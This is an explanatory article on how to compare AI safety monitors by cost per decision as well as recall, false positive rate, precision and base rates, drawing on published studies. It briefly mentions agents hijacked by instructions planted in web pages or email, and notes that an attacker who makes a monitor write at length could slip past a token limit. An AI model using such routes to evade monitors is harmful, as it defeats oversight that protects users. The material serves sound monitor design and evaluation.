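# Comparing AI safety monitors by cost per decision as well as accuracy

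## What is a safety monitor, and why is accuracy not enough to compare two of them?

A safety monitor is a classifier that labels a request, a reply or an action of an AI system as harmful or harmless while the system is in use. Companies run monitors alongside their main models because training does not make a model behave well every time. When a monitor flags an item, the operator can block it, pass it to a human reviewer or have the system try another way.

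The simplest monitor reads the user's request once, before the main model answers. A monitor on the reply has less time, because chatbots show their answers piece by piece, and a verdict on the finished answer comes after the user has read it. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) reruns a small monitor after every sentence and cuts the answer off as soon as the estimated probability of harm is too high, so a harmless reply of ten sentences needs ten verdicts.

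Monitors can also check the actions of an AI agent, which is a language model that uses tools to do things like run commands, fetch web pages and send email. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that checks the riskier actions of the company's coding agent before they take effect. For example, it should block an agent that is told to "clean up old branches" and starts deleting shared copies of the code, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In August 2026 the company made this monitor the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The monitor replaces a prompt that asked users to approve each action, which they did 97% of the time.

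A direct monitor gives its verdict at once, while a reasoning monitor is a language model that writes out its reasoning about the item before giving one. The difference in cost comes mostly from this writing, because language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each new token takes another pass of computation through the model. The direct monitor in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) writes exactly one token, allow or block, and its designers aim to keep 90% of calls under a tenth of a second. In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien trained monitors on written reasoning of various lengths, with a single sentence averaging 15 tokens and a full explanation 300.

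The slowdown from using a reasoning monitor depends on the models and the hardware. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports 0.664 seconds per item for a reasoning monitor and 0.067 for a direct one, a factor of ten, while Na measured a factor of about 150 between two monitors that read images as well as text. This becomes a serious expense for a large operator. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which presents a reasoning monitor that applies any written policy the developer supplies, reports that safety reasoning used up to 16% of total compute in some of the company's launches. In return, the operator can change the policy without retraining anything and can read the monitor's reasons for its decisions. OpenAI also concedes that the method is hard to scale to everything on a platform.

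### Monitors A and B

In this invented example, an operator has to choose between two monitors for a stream of 1,000,000 items, of which 1,000 are harmful. Monitor A answers directly. It catches 80% of the harmful items, wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, and costs 1 unit per item. Monitor B writes out its reasoning first. It catches 90% of the harmful items and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. Its cost varies with how much it writes, averaging 20 units per item. The comparison works the same way whether a unit is a fraction of a cent or an amount of computing time.

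A monitor's recall is the share of harmful items it flags, so A's recall is 80% (800 of 1,000). In a real test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which one approval prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. The company's monitor blocked 937 of those commands, a recall of 89%. The testers stopped 143, or 13.6%.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the monitor flags. A's rate is 2%, which produces 19,980 false alarms because there are 999,000 harmless items. The operator sets a threshold, and the monitor flags any item that scores above it. Lowering the threshold, for example from 0.5 to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, usually raises both recall and the false positive rate. A monitor that flags everything has a recall of 100%, so a recall figure is nearly meaningless without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

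Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful. A flags 800 harmful and 19,980 harmless items, so its precision is 3.8%, and a reviewer would find about 25 false alerts for every true one. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays near the lower of the two. A's F1 on this traffic is 0.07. Sreedhar et al. and Na both score their monitors by F1.

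Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. Suppose the operator tries both monitors on a test set that is half harmful and half harmless. A gets 80% of one half right and 98% of the other, for an average of 89%. B gets 90% and 99.5%, for an average of 94.75%. B looks better by 5.75 points, but it is hard to tell from that whether the difference is large. The results on real traffic follow, with a third option that flags nothing.

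| | Monitor A | Monitor B | Flag nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the half-harmful test set | 89% | 94.75% | 50% |
| Accuracy on the real traffic | 97.98% | 99.49% | 99.9% |
| Harmful items caught, of 1,000 | 800 | 900 | 0 |
| False alarms | 19,980 | 4,995 | 0 |
| Precision | 3.8% | 15.3% | undefined |
| Total cost in units | 1,000,000 | 20,000,000 | 0 |

B catches 100 more harmful items and raises 14,985 fewer false alarms, for 19 million more units. Readers can't calculate these differences from the two accuracy scores alone.

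The last column looks odd because a monitor that never flags anything is more accurate on this traffic than either A or B. It is right about all 999,000 harmless items and wrong about only the 1,000 harmful ones. Google gives developers a similar example, in which the rarer class makes up 1% of the data and a model that always answers "no" scores 99% "despite being useless". It advises them to avoid accuracy on lopsided data.

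Compared with flagging nothing, a monitor gains one correct verdict for each harmful item it catches and loses one for each false alarm. A gains 800 and loses 19,980. A monitor is therefore more accurate than flagging nothing only if more than half of its alerts are true. That would require about 2.4% of the traffic to be harmful for A, and about 0.55% for B. Below those levels, an operator who cared only about accuracy would switch the monitor off. Operators keep it on because letting a harmful item through is usually much worse than stopping a harmless one, while accuracy gives both mistakes equal weight.

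### How rare harm changes the result

The base rate is the share of all items that are harmful, 0.1% in the example. Real base rates can be similarly low. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania, but cautions that these estimates could change materially. Other kinds of harm will have different base rates, and many have no public figure.

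Test sets look very different. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviews eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving agents, such as agents following instructions that an attacker planted in a web page or an email. In the test sets that mixed good and bad cases, between 16% and 86% of the cases were bad. None of the eleven evaluations varied that share.

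There is a decent reason to load a test set with harm. At a base rate of 0.1%, a set of 2,000 items would contain two harmful ones, and nobody can estimate recall from two items. Nor does the loading distort recall or the false positive rate, since the first looks only at harmful items and the second only at harmless ones. The trouble starts with measures that mix both groups: accuracy, precision and F1. Anyone who knows the recall and the false positive rate can work out the precision at any base rate *b*:

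precision = (*b* × recall) / (*b* × recall + (1 − *b*) × false positive rate)

For monitor A, the formula gives 97.6% when half the items are harmful and 3.8% when one in a thousand is. Its F1 drops from 0.88 to 0.07, even though the monitor and its threshold are the same in both cases.

Abbasi and colleagues calculated this effect for their own simple detector, which has a recall of 77.1% and a false positive rate of 19.2%. If 2% of sessions are attacks, its precision is 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for each true one. Security researchers have long known about this effect. Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate limits the performance of software that looks for break-ins to computer systems. The same is true of Monitor A. Raising its recall from 80% to 100% would increase its precision only to 4.8%, whereas halving its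 false positive rate would increase it to 7.4%.

Low false positive rates therefore matter most, but they are hard to measure. In *SITO*, a study commissioned by a software company, Tuzhykov (2026) tested a commercial text-safety service on synthetic messages, about half of them harmful. On English messages about social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or secrets), the service reached 94.1% accuracy and 95.7% precision. With harm at 1% of traffic, the same error rates imply a precision of about 18%, and the study's cautious lower bound is 8.3%. The service raised no false alarms on payment fraud, but that test had only 234 English messages, about half of them harmless, so the true false positive rate could still be as high as 3.2%. With harm at 1% of traffic, the lower bound on precision for payment fraud is 19.5%. A test of this size could not separate A from B either,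 because on 100 harmless items A would raise an average of two false alarms and B an average of 0.5.

A monitor's false positive rate also depends on the kind of harmless traffic it sees. Abbasi and colleagues' simple detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless traffic were ordinary and 3.9% if all of it were hard. A false positive rate of 2% or 0.5% therefore applies to a particular mix of traffic, and an operator whose users write crime fiction or study malware should expect a higher rate.

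### The ROC curve

Some studies avoid choosing a threshold by drawing a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. Monitor A is one point on such a curve, with a false positive rate of 2% and recall of 80%. The area under the curve is a useful summary of how well a monitor ranks items. It gives the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. But the curve is the same at every base rate, so a monitor with a large area can still raise many false alarms. For example, the simple detector with 12.2 false alerts for each true one has an area of 0.879.

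Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, trace the problem to a natural misreading of specificity, the share of harmless items that a classifier leaves alone. A wrongly flags 19,980 of the 999,000 harmless items, even though its specificity of 98% sounds excellent. They recommend plotting precision against recall when harmful cases are few. This helps if the test data have a realistic base rate or the researcher corrects for it with the formula above.

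Two monitors can also have nearly the same area but behave quite differently in use. Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck, a published set of instructions for monitoring agents, on two language models and got areas of 0.930 and 0.934. With AlignmentCheck's own decision rule, the two versions caught similar shares of hijacked sessions (90.0% and 88.3%), but the first flagged 17.3% of harmless sessions and the second flagged 3.8%. At a 2% attack rate, precision would be 9.6% for the first and 32% for the second.

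An operator therefore needs to know the recall and false positive rate of A and B, each at the threshold it will run at, and the base rate of the traffic. These figures still leave out the cost per item, which is in the last row of the table. Accuracy, precision, F1 and the area under the curve don't include cost either, so B would have the same scores whether it cost 2 units per item or 2,000.

B makes fewer errors of both kinds but costs twenty times as much. Whether 100 more catches and 14,985 fewer false alarms are worth the extra 19 million units depends on how much a missed item and a false alarm cost the operator, which can't be learned by testing the monitors. The operator could also lower A's threshold and hire reviewers for the extra alerts, or run A on everything and B only on the items A scores as suspicious. One of these arrangements might catch more harm than B does, for the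 same 20 million units or far fewer.

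## How is the cost of one decision measured when reasoning length varies?

Monitor B costs 20 units per item on average, but the cost varies widely between items. To measure that average accurately, an operator has to know which expenses to count and count them on enough items from the right kind of traffic.

### What goes into the bill

A language model reads tokens and writes tokens, and providers charge different prices for the two. One attempt at a verdict costs

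uncached input tokens × input price + cached input tokens × cached price + (reasoning tokens + answer tokens) × output price

The input consists of the monitor's instructions, usually with a written policy, followed by the item. A model computes intermediate results for everything it reads. When the next input begins with the same text, the server can load the stored results for that text instead of recomputing them, and providers charge less for these cached tokens. The monitor in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* also reuses stored results within a single verdict. It generates an argument that a request is harmless, then one that it is harmful, and then compares the two, without reprocessing the request at each step.

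Suppose a provider charges $1 per million uncached input tokens, $0.10 per million cached ones and $5 per million output tokens (invented prices). A monitor reads 2,000 tokens of cached instructions and a 500-token item, then writes 235 tokens of reasoning and a 5-token answer. The item costs $0.0005, the instructions $0.0002 and the output $0.0012, for a total of $0.0019. Output tokens are 9% of the tokens but 63% of the cost. Without caching, the total would be $0.0037.

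Caching saves even more with agents, because a monitor may have to reread the whole session before each action. If a session has 50 actions and each adds 500 tokens, the monitor reads 637,500 tokens, of which only 25,000 are new. At the same prices, this costs $0.64 without caching and about $0.09 with it. But providers delete stored results after a while, so an operator with infrequent requests will often pay the full price. A test that sends all its items in one burst can therefore underestimate the monitor's cost in deployment.

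Retries also add to the cost. When the operator's software can't parse a monitor's output as a verdict, the operator has to ask again and pay for both attempts. The simplest way to include this is to divide the cost of all attempts by the number of usable verdicts. If 2% of attempts fail, and they are no longer than the rest, the cost per verdict rises by about 2%.

The operator should count the tokens the monitor writes, because its settings don't reliably indicate how much it will reason. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, wrote out reasoning on all 1,000 test items even with its reasoning switched off.

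A monitor can write many tokens even in a mode that actually skips reasoning. *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks each input against a list of policies. With reasoning off, it still wrote 116 tokens per item because it returns a formatted verdict for every policy.

### Units of cost

Researchers state the cost of a monitor in at least five units, and each leaves something out.

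| Unit | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Tokens | The size of the model, and the difference between reading and writing |
| FLOPs (arithmetic operations) | Time the hardware spends fetching data or standing idle |
| Dollars | How much of the price is the provider's margin, and how soon it will change |
| Seconds | How many machines run the monitor, and how many items they handle at once |
| Share of the monitored model's compute | The absolute amount |

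A monitor that writes more tokens than another can still take less time. On the same four GPUs (the processors that run these models), Kazemi Rad and colleagues' monitor wrote 1,069 tokens per item in 11.6 seconds with reasoning on, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, at its medium setting, wrote 570 tokens in 22.1 seconds. The first model is much smaller, so it writes each token faster. For direct monitors, the token count explains very little of the difference in time. One took 1.32 seconds to write a single token, and another took 1.44 seconds to write about 21.

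Counting FLOPs has a different problem, which is that it can misrepresent how long a decision takes. A model can process all its input tokens together, but it writes its output one token at a time, which uses the hardware poorly. In Na's measurements, a reasoning monitor took about 42 milliseconds to write each token, while a slightly smaller direct monitor read the entire request and reply in 68 milliseconds. Reading hundreds of tokens takes far more arithmetic than writing one, but here it took less than twice as long.

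Dollars are the natural unit for a budget, and the only one of the five that can also include human reviewers' wages. A company can see how much monitoring adds to its existing bill when the cost is given as a share of the monitored model's compute, like the 16% that OpenAI reported for some launches. But that percentage depends on the cost of the reply being checked, so a $0.0019 verdict adds 19% to a one-cent reply and 1.9% to a ten-cent reply. If a study publishes the average number of tokens of each type and the model's name, readers can work out most of the other units.

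### Delay and expense

Expense is what the operator pays for all the verdicts together, and delay is how long one user waits for one verdict. One can change without the other. For example, if the monitor checks a request while the main model is preparing its reply, the user waits less but the operator pays the same.

Batching, which means processing many items at once, can lower the cost per decision while lengthening the wait for each one. To write one token, a GPU has to fetch the model's weights from memory, and in a batch one fetch serves every item. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu timed a reasoning monitor both ways on one GPU in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026). It took 9.82 seconds per item when processing items singly and 0.664 seconds per item in batches of 50. If the GPU rents for $3 an hour, the cost falls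 from about 0.8 cents per decision to 0.06 cents.

The 0.664 seconds per item that *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* gives for this monitor is an average over the batch, so it almost certainly describes the processing time used per item and not the delay a user would notice. The monitor finishes 1.51 items per second, so a batch of 50 takes about 33 seconds, and a user whose item is in it could wait that long. Batching cut the average processing time per verdict by a factor of 15 but may have more than tripled the wait.

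### A few long items can dominate the bill

Suppose a reasoning monitor writes 100 tokens on 90% of items, 500 on 9% and 10,000 on the remaining 1%. The median is 100 tokens. The mean is

0.90 × 100 + 0.09 × 500 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 90 + 45 + 100 = 235

The rarest 1% of items accounts for 100 of those 235 tokens, or about 43%. An operator who budgeted for the median would run out of money less than halfway through the traffic.

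The bill depends on the mean token count, because the operator pays for every token. Users care more about the percentiles, because each of them waits only for their own item. At 25 tokens per second, roughly what Kazemi Rad and colleagues measured for gpt-oss-safeguard, most users in this example would wait 4 seconds, some would wait 20, and one in a hundred would wait almost seven minutes. Batching lengthens these waits if no result is returned until the slowest item finishes, since 39% of batches of 50 would contain at least one 10,000-token item. Many servers avoid this by replacing each item with a new one as soon as it finishes.

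Real outputs can be at least this lopsided. In *Acceptance Is Not Speed* (2026), a study of methods for faster text generation, a model worked on eight competition mathematics problems, and the two runs that reached the token limit used 61% of all the tokens. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) offers an explanation. In some runs, the model's chance of stopping after each token stays close to zero for long stretches, for example while it still has brackets to close in a piece of code. With enough such runs, the probability of an output longer than *n* tokens falls only in proportion to 1/*n*^α, where α is a constant. It would fall much faster if the chance of stopping were the same after every token. If α were 1.5, outputs ten times as long would be only about 32 times as rare. If α were 1 or less, the mean length would keep growing as the operator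 raised the token limit.

Length also varies between runs on the same input. *Robust Length Prediction* (2026) ran selected prompts 100 times each and found patterns consistent with heavy tails, where a few runs are far longer than the rest. An item that cost little in testing may therefore cost much more in use. These studies covered models that solve problems or answer users. Monitors may behave differently, but published tests of them mostly give only an average.

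### How many items does a test need?

A test of 200 items from the example would contain two 10,000-token items on average. There is a 13% chance (0.99^200) that it would contain none, which would give a mean near 136 tokens instead of 235, and a 14% chance that it would contain four or more, which would give a mean near 334 or higher. The same monitor's measured mean could therefore more than double depending on which 200 items the tester happened to pick.

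*Acceptance Is Not Speed* describes a real case of this. A coding agent tried to shorten a model's outputs by adjusting a rule and testing each version on the same eight problems. After eleven rounds, the best version had cut the mean from 13,364 tokens to 10,534. On the full set of 30 problems, the same version raised the mean from 9,270 to 10,363. Choosing the best of several versions on so few problems probably made the error worse, because a version could score best by luck.

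Testers usually show this uncertainty with a bootstrap interval. They draw a new sample of the same size from the measured items, with replacement, and calculate its mean. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these means form the interval. If the test includes several runs per item, each item's runs should stay together. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) resamples whole questions 10,000 times, keeping all 16 responses to each.

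A bootstrap can't account for items that weren't in the test. If the 200 items include no 10,000-token item, the interval will run from about 120 to 152 tokens, which is narrow but far below the true mean of 235. A test needs about 300 items to have a 95% chance of including at least one 10,000-token item, because these make up only 1% of all items. Estimating the mean to within 10% takes about 6,800 items, because the standard deviation is 988 tokens, more than four times the mean.

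A report on 10,000 items might look like this, if the sample happened to match the true shares exactly:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean tokens, with 95% bootstrap interval | 235 (about 216 to 254) |
| Median | 100 |
| 95th percentile | 500 |
| 99th percentile | 500 |
| Share of tokens used by the longest 1% of items | 43% |
| Items that reached the token limit of 16,000 | 0 |

The 99th percentile is the length that 99% of items don't exceed. Here it is only 500 tokens, but one more long item would raise it to 10,000. The share of tokens used by the longest 1% of items is steadier and more informative about the operator's bill, so it is worth reporting alongside the mean and the percentiles.

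### Token limits and unfinished verdicts

Operators can limit how many tokens a monitor may write. In the example, a limit of 1,000 tokens would reduce the mean by 38%, from 235 to 145, but the monitor would fail to finish on 1% of items. The operator would then have to decide how to handle those items.

If 1% of the 999,000 harmless items in the earlier example reached the limit, flagging every item that reached it would add up to 9,990 false alarms, twice as many as monitor B raises now. Letting them all through would miss any harmful ones, and an attacker who could make the monitor write at length could get past it every time. Running them again without the limit would usually produce a verdict, but it would raise the mean to 245 tokens, higher than if there had never been a limit.

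Another option is to make the model answer from its unfinished reasoning, as *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) does in a study of when models should decline to answer. The limit was meant to let 90% of the reasoning texts finish, but no combination of model and test reached 90%, so the study used 2,048 tokens throughout. One training method reached the limit on 41.9% of items in one test and 25.7% in another, compared with 35.5% and 12.5% for the other method. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* acknowledges that its comparison therefore mixes the quality of the answers with how often the limit interrupted them. A comparison of two monitors would have the same problem if their rates of unfinished verdicts differed.

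The token limit is a poor measure of cost. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a book on testing and running these models, reports that raising the limit from 256 tokens to 1,024 improved the results on 197 of 512 items and worsened none. In another test, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 improved nothing and added only 2.9 tokens on average, because nearly all the answers had already finished within 1,024 tokens. In the 235-token example, by contrast, raising the limit from 1,000 to 10,000 would add 90 tokens.

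Token limits also tend to cut off responses to the hardest items. *GTA* (2026), a test of reasoning about networks, used a limit of 8,192 tokens, which cut off 0.5% of outputs on easy problems and 2.1% on hard ones. Dropping unfinished items from a test would therefore remove a larger share of hard items than easy ones, making the monitor look cheaper and more accurate than it is. *DiffAdapt* (2025) first runs each model with a generous limit to see how many tokens it needs. For one small model, the longest responses were about 1,500 tokens on school mathematics and 18,000 on competition problems.

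When many responses reach the token limit, high percentiles don't help compare models. In *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning*, the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles all equal the 16,384-token limit for all four models. But the share of responses at or above the limit differs, at 14.2% for one model and 12.4% for another.

### From the test set to real traffic

A test set that is half harmful can give the wrong cost as well as the wrong precision. If *b* is the base rate, then

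mean cost on real traffic = *b* × mean cost of harmful items + (1 − *b*) × mean cost of harmless items

Suppose a monitor writes 600 tokens on the average harmful item and 150 on the average harmless one. Its mean is 375 tokens on a half-harmful test set but 150.45 on traffic where 0.1% of items are harmful, so the test overstates the cost by a factor of about 2.5. If the lengths were swapped, the test mean would still be 375 tokens, but the mean on traffic would be almost 600.

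The direction of the error is hard to predict. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports longer responses to harmless prompts than to harmful ones in two families of models. That pattern may not hold for monitors, because those models were answering the prompts and a refusal can be short, whereas a monitor has to reach a verdict either way. The study's plots also omit the longest 1% of responses for readability. In the 235-token example, the same cut would remove 43% of the cost.

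Reasoning length may depend more on difficulty than on harm. *RAPO* (2026) argues that models need more safety reasoning when an attack is more complex, though this too concerns models that answer users. Some monitors learn to write more on hard cases. When Kazemi Rad and colleagues let their monitor reason only about the policies it judged difficult to apply, its average output fell from 1,069 tokens to 669. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) trains its monitor with a penalty for exceeding a target length, but only when the answer is correct, so the training does little to shorten reasoning on items the monitor often gets wrong. But Na found almost no correlation (−0.03) between the length of a monitor's reasoning and whether its verdict was right. If wrong verdicts are a fair sign of difficulty, that monitor did not write noticeably more on hard items.

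The formula can also use finer groups, such as ordinary harmless requests and harmless requests that resemble attacks, each weighted by its share of real traffic. But reweighting doesn't enlarge the sample. A half-harmful test set of 200 items has only 100 harmless ones, and when harmful requests are rare in real traffic, those 100 determine nearly all of the estimated cost. If very long items make up 1% of harmful and harmless requests alike, there is a 37% chance that the harmless half contains none.

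The operator can measure cost without labels because token counts are available for any item, whereas measuring recall requires items that someone has already identified as harmful. Running the monitor on 10,000 random items from live traffic would cost about $19 at the invented prices above and would make the reweighting unnecessary.

### Why published costs are hard to compare

Some published costs are deliberately incomplete. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) treats thinking tokens as free, and *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) uses some illustrative costs because the real ones are confidential. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the recorded input and output tokens by list prices, a method that is easier for others to reuse.

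Na timed a reasoning monitor and a direct one on the same GPU and found that the reasoning monitor took about 150 times as long. Counting passes through the model would have given a factor of about 239, one pass for each of the 238 written tokens and one for the verdict, but stored results make each extra token faster than a full pass. The reasoning monitor's time of 10 seconds is a median, so the ratio of mean times could be higher if a few items ran very long. Na's speed-up of about 1.1 for a version of the reasoning monitor that uses fewer tokens comes from published token savings, not from timing.

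Hardware and batch size cause the largest discrepancies between reported speed-ups. Islam and colleagues compare several monitors that replace written reasoning with internal computation. Earlier studies had reported that such monitors were 8.9 to 12.9 times faster than monitors that write out their reasoning, but the studies used different GPUs and batch sizes and sometimes didn't state them. Islam and colleagues report that their own monitor is 133 times faster when it gives only a verdict and handles one item at a time, but 22.6 times faster in batches of 50. Batching made the written reasoning about 17 times faster per item but the verdict only about 3 times faster, because the verdict involved much less writing to speed up.

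They warn against comparing absolute times across studies, and instead report each monitor's speed-up over its own slower baseline. This removes some of the differences in hardware, but it doesn't make the speed-ups fully comparable, because they also depend on batch size. When their monitor also writes an explanation, its speed-up falls from 19.4 to 10.9 between the two batch sizes, with the same models on the same GPU.

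Readers can't directly compare slowdowns from different studies. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* reports a tenfold slowdown for its own monitor and cites Sreedhar and colleagues, whose monitor took 2.7 times as long as a direct one when its reasoning was unrestricted and 1.35 times as long when it was limited to a single sentence. Sreedhar and colleagues used eight GPUs and software that forms batches as requests arrive, whereas the tenfold figure came from a single GPU of a newer type. An operator who wants to know how much slower or more expensive one monitor would be than another has to run both on the live system's hardware and at its batch size.

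## Does longer reasoning make a monitor's decisions better?

Every token of reasoning adds to the cost of a verdict, so an operator needs to know how much it improves the verdict. In the main study of reasoning length, one sentence of reasoning did about as well as fifteen on standard tests. When the operator can tolerate only a few false alarms, monitors have mostly done better without reasoning. Long reasoning has helped most with policies that the monitor didn't see in training.

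### How a reasoning monitor learns and produces a score

Developers train a direct monitor on items that people or other models have labelled as harmful or harmless. A reasoning monitor also needs a trace for each item, a written explanation that leads to the label. Traces usually come from a stronger model. Sreedhar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion parameters, the safety policy, the item and its correct label, and asked it to reason about why the label was right. They read 100 of the traces and found repetition, rambling and explanations that openly mentioned the label they were supposed to arrive at. After filtering and regenerating the bad traces, they fine-tuned a much smaller open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adjusting its weights to make it more likely to write the trace and then the correct label.

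Many later studies use GuardReasoner, a 2025 reasoning monitor trained on traces from OpenAI's GPT-4o, as a baseline. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) describes GuardReasoner's training set of about 127,000 examples, each with separate reasoning about whether the request is harmful, whether the reply refuses it and whether the reply is harmful. GuardReasoner's developers then trained it further on hard examples, using pairs of better and worse answers. This second stage may have added little. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.8193 from fine-tuning alone, against 0.8205 for the released version with one billion parameters.

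Some developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own reasoning and gets a reward when its final label is right. When Sreedhar and colleagues tried this, their best run improved one task by 1%, made all the others 1–2% worse and lowered the average F1 by 1.1%.

To set a threshold, the operator needs a score as well as a verdict. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, a study from Apple, let the model finish its reasoning and then add the beginning of the answer, up to the point where the next word has to be "Safe" or "Unsafe". The model assigns a probability to each word, and the score is

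score = P(Unsafe) / (P(Unsafe) + P(Safe))

For a direct verdict, they add the same text immediately after the item. They can therefore compare one model's scores with and without reasoning.

Asking the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 worked worse than using its word probabilities. Without reasoning, QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, averaged 30.6% recall at a 1% false positive rate with word probabilities and 10.0% with stated confidence. On several benchmarks, recall with stated confidence was zero at that false positive rate. Chegini and colleagues suggest that stated confidence takes too few distinct values to allow fine adjustments of the threshold.

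### One sentence of reasoning or fifteen

To isolate the effect of length, Sreedhar and colleagues kept the base model and training items the same and changed only the reasoning traces. The full traces averaged 15 sentences, or about 300 tokens. They used DeepSeek-R1 to rewrite these at fixed lengths from one sentence (15 tokens on average) to ten, and trained a separate monitor on each version. Because each monitor learns its reasoning length in training, it finishes its verdicts, whereas a hard token limit cuts some of them off.

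| Monitor (Llama-3.1-8B) | F1 on standard benchmarks | F1 on custom policies | Time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.832 | 0.845 | 0.019 seconds |
| One sentence of reasoning | 0.841 | 0.854 | 34.9% more |
| Full reasoning | 0.841 | 0.878 | 170.7% more |
| Switchable, with reasoning off | 0.847 | 0.855 | same as direct |

On the standard benchmarks, one sentence of reasoning raised F1 by 0.009, and the other 285 tokens did not raise it further. Even the 0.009 gain is small, because average F1 varied with a standard deviation of 0.005 across monitors trained on four different random sets of 5,000 examples.

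Longer reasoning looks more useful on custom policies, where the operator supplies rules that may contradict what the monitor learned in training. The advantage comes entirely from one of the two benchmarks, CoSA, which has settings with unusual standards, such as a game that permits slurs or a film project that needs graphic descriptions. Full reasoning scored 0.882 on CoSA, compared with 0.837 for one-sentence reasoning. Both scored 0.876 on the other benchmark, DynaGuardrail, which has rules such as a ban on tax advice.

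That advantage is less certain than it looks. The full-reasoning score on CoSA varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.020. Several monitors also got exactly 0.973 or 0.944 in one of the five CoSA settings, which suggests that this setting contains a few dozen harmful items at most. With a smaller base model, Gemma-3-4B, full reasoning was still ahead on CoSA (0.837 against 0.819) but behind on DynaGuardrail (0.830 against 0.866). Its average over both benchmarks was 0.834, compared with 0.840 for one sentence of reasoning and 0.831 for none.

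More varied training data helped about as much as longer reasoning. Adding a dataset of 1,080 dialogues in which the monitor has to judge whether the user is keeping to the permitted topics raised the one-sentence monitor's F1 on custom policies from 0.854 to 0.876, almost the same as full reasoning without the extra data. Combining the extra data with full reasoning gave the best result, 0.893. Longer reasoning adds to the operator's cost on every item, while the developer pays for the extra training only once.

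The last row of the table describes a monitor that can switch its reasoning on or off. Half of its training examples included reasoning traces and half had only labels, and a marker at the start of each item sets the mode. With reasoning off, it beat the ordinary direct monitor by 0.015 on the standard benchmarks and took no longer. With reasoning on, it scored 0.846, so the benefit on these benchmarks came from training on traces, not from writing them during use. On custom policies, reasoning raised F1 from 0.855 to 0.868. Sreedhar and colleagues therefore suggest leaving reasoning off by default and turning it on when the policy changes. The pattern was weaker with Gemma-3-4B, where the switchable monitor scored 0.816 on standard benchmarks with reasoning off and 0.830 with it on.

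### Recall when false alarms must be rare

An F1 score measures a monitor's performance at a single threshold, usually the default of 0.5. Chegini and colleagues studied what happens when the operator raises the threshold to keep false alarms rare. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on GuardReasoner's training data and tested it in both modes on nine safety datasets.

| Measure | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
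|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.855 | 0.884 |
| Recall at a 5% false positive rate | 46.0% | 62.6% |
| Recall at a 3% false positive rate | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Recall at a 0.1% false positive rate | 3.7% | 19.8% |

The model's accuracy scores are higher with reasoning, but its results in every other row are better with the direct verdict. At the default threshold, the model with reasoning caught 76.9% of harmful items and flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. In the earlier example of 1,000,000 items with 1,000 harmful ones, that would mean about 153,000 false alarms. An operator who could handle only 10,000 would need a false positive rate of about 1%, at which the model would catch 138 harmful items with reasoning and 400 without it.

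Open reasoning models that were not specially trained as monitors showed the same pattern. At a 1% false positive rate, K2-Think's recall was 16.1% with reasoning and 39.8% without. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs had a recall of 22.3% with reasoning and 39.9% without. Each model's accuracy with and without reasoning differed by less than two percentage points.

Reasoning did better on the study's other task, checking whether an answer agrees with a source document. At a 1% false positive rate, Lynx-8B, a model trained for this task, caught 35.4% of unsupported answers with reasoning and 46.5% without. At 15%, it caught 77.9% with reasoning and 71.6% without. On one set of questions about COVID-19, reasoning helped QwQ-32B even at a 1% false positive rate, where it caught 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without. At the default threshold, it wrongly flagged only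 2.4% of the good answers in that set, so a stricter threshold had few errors to remove.

### Why confident errors reduce recall

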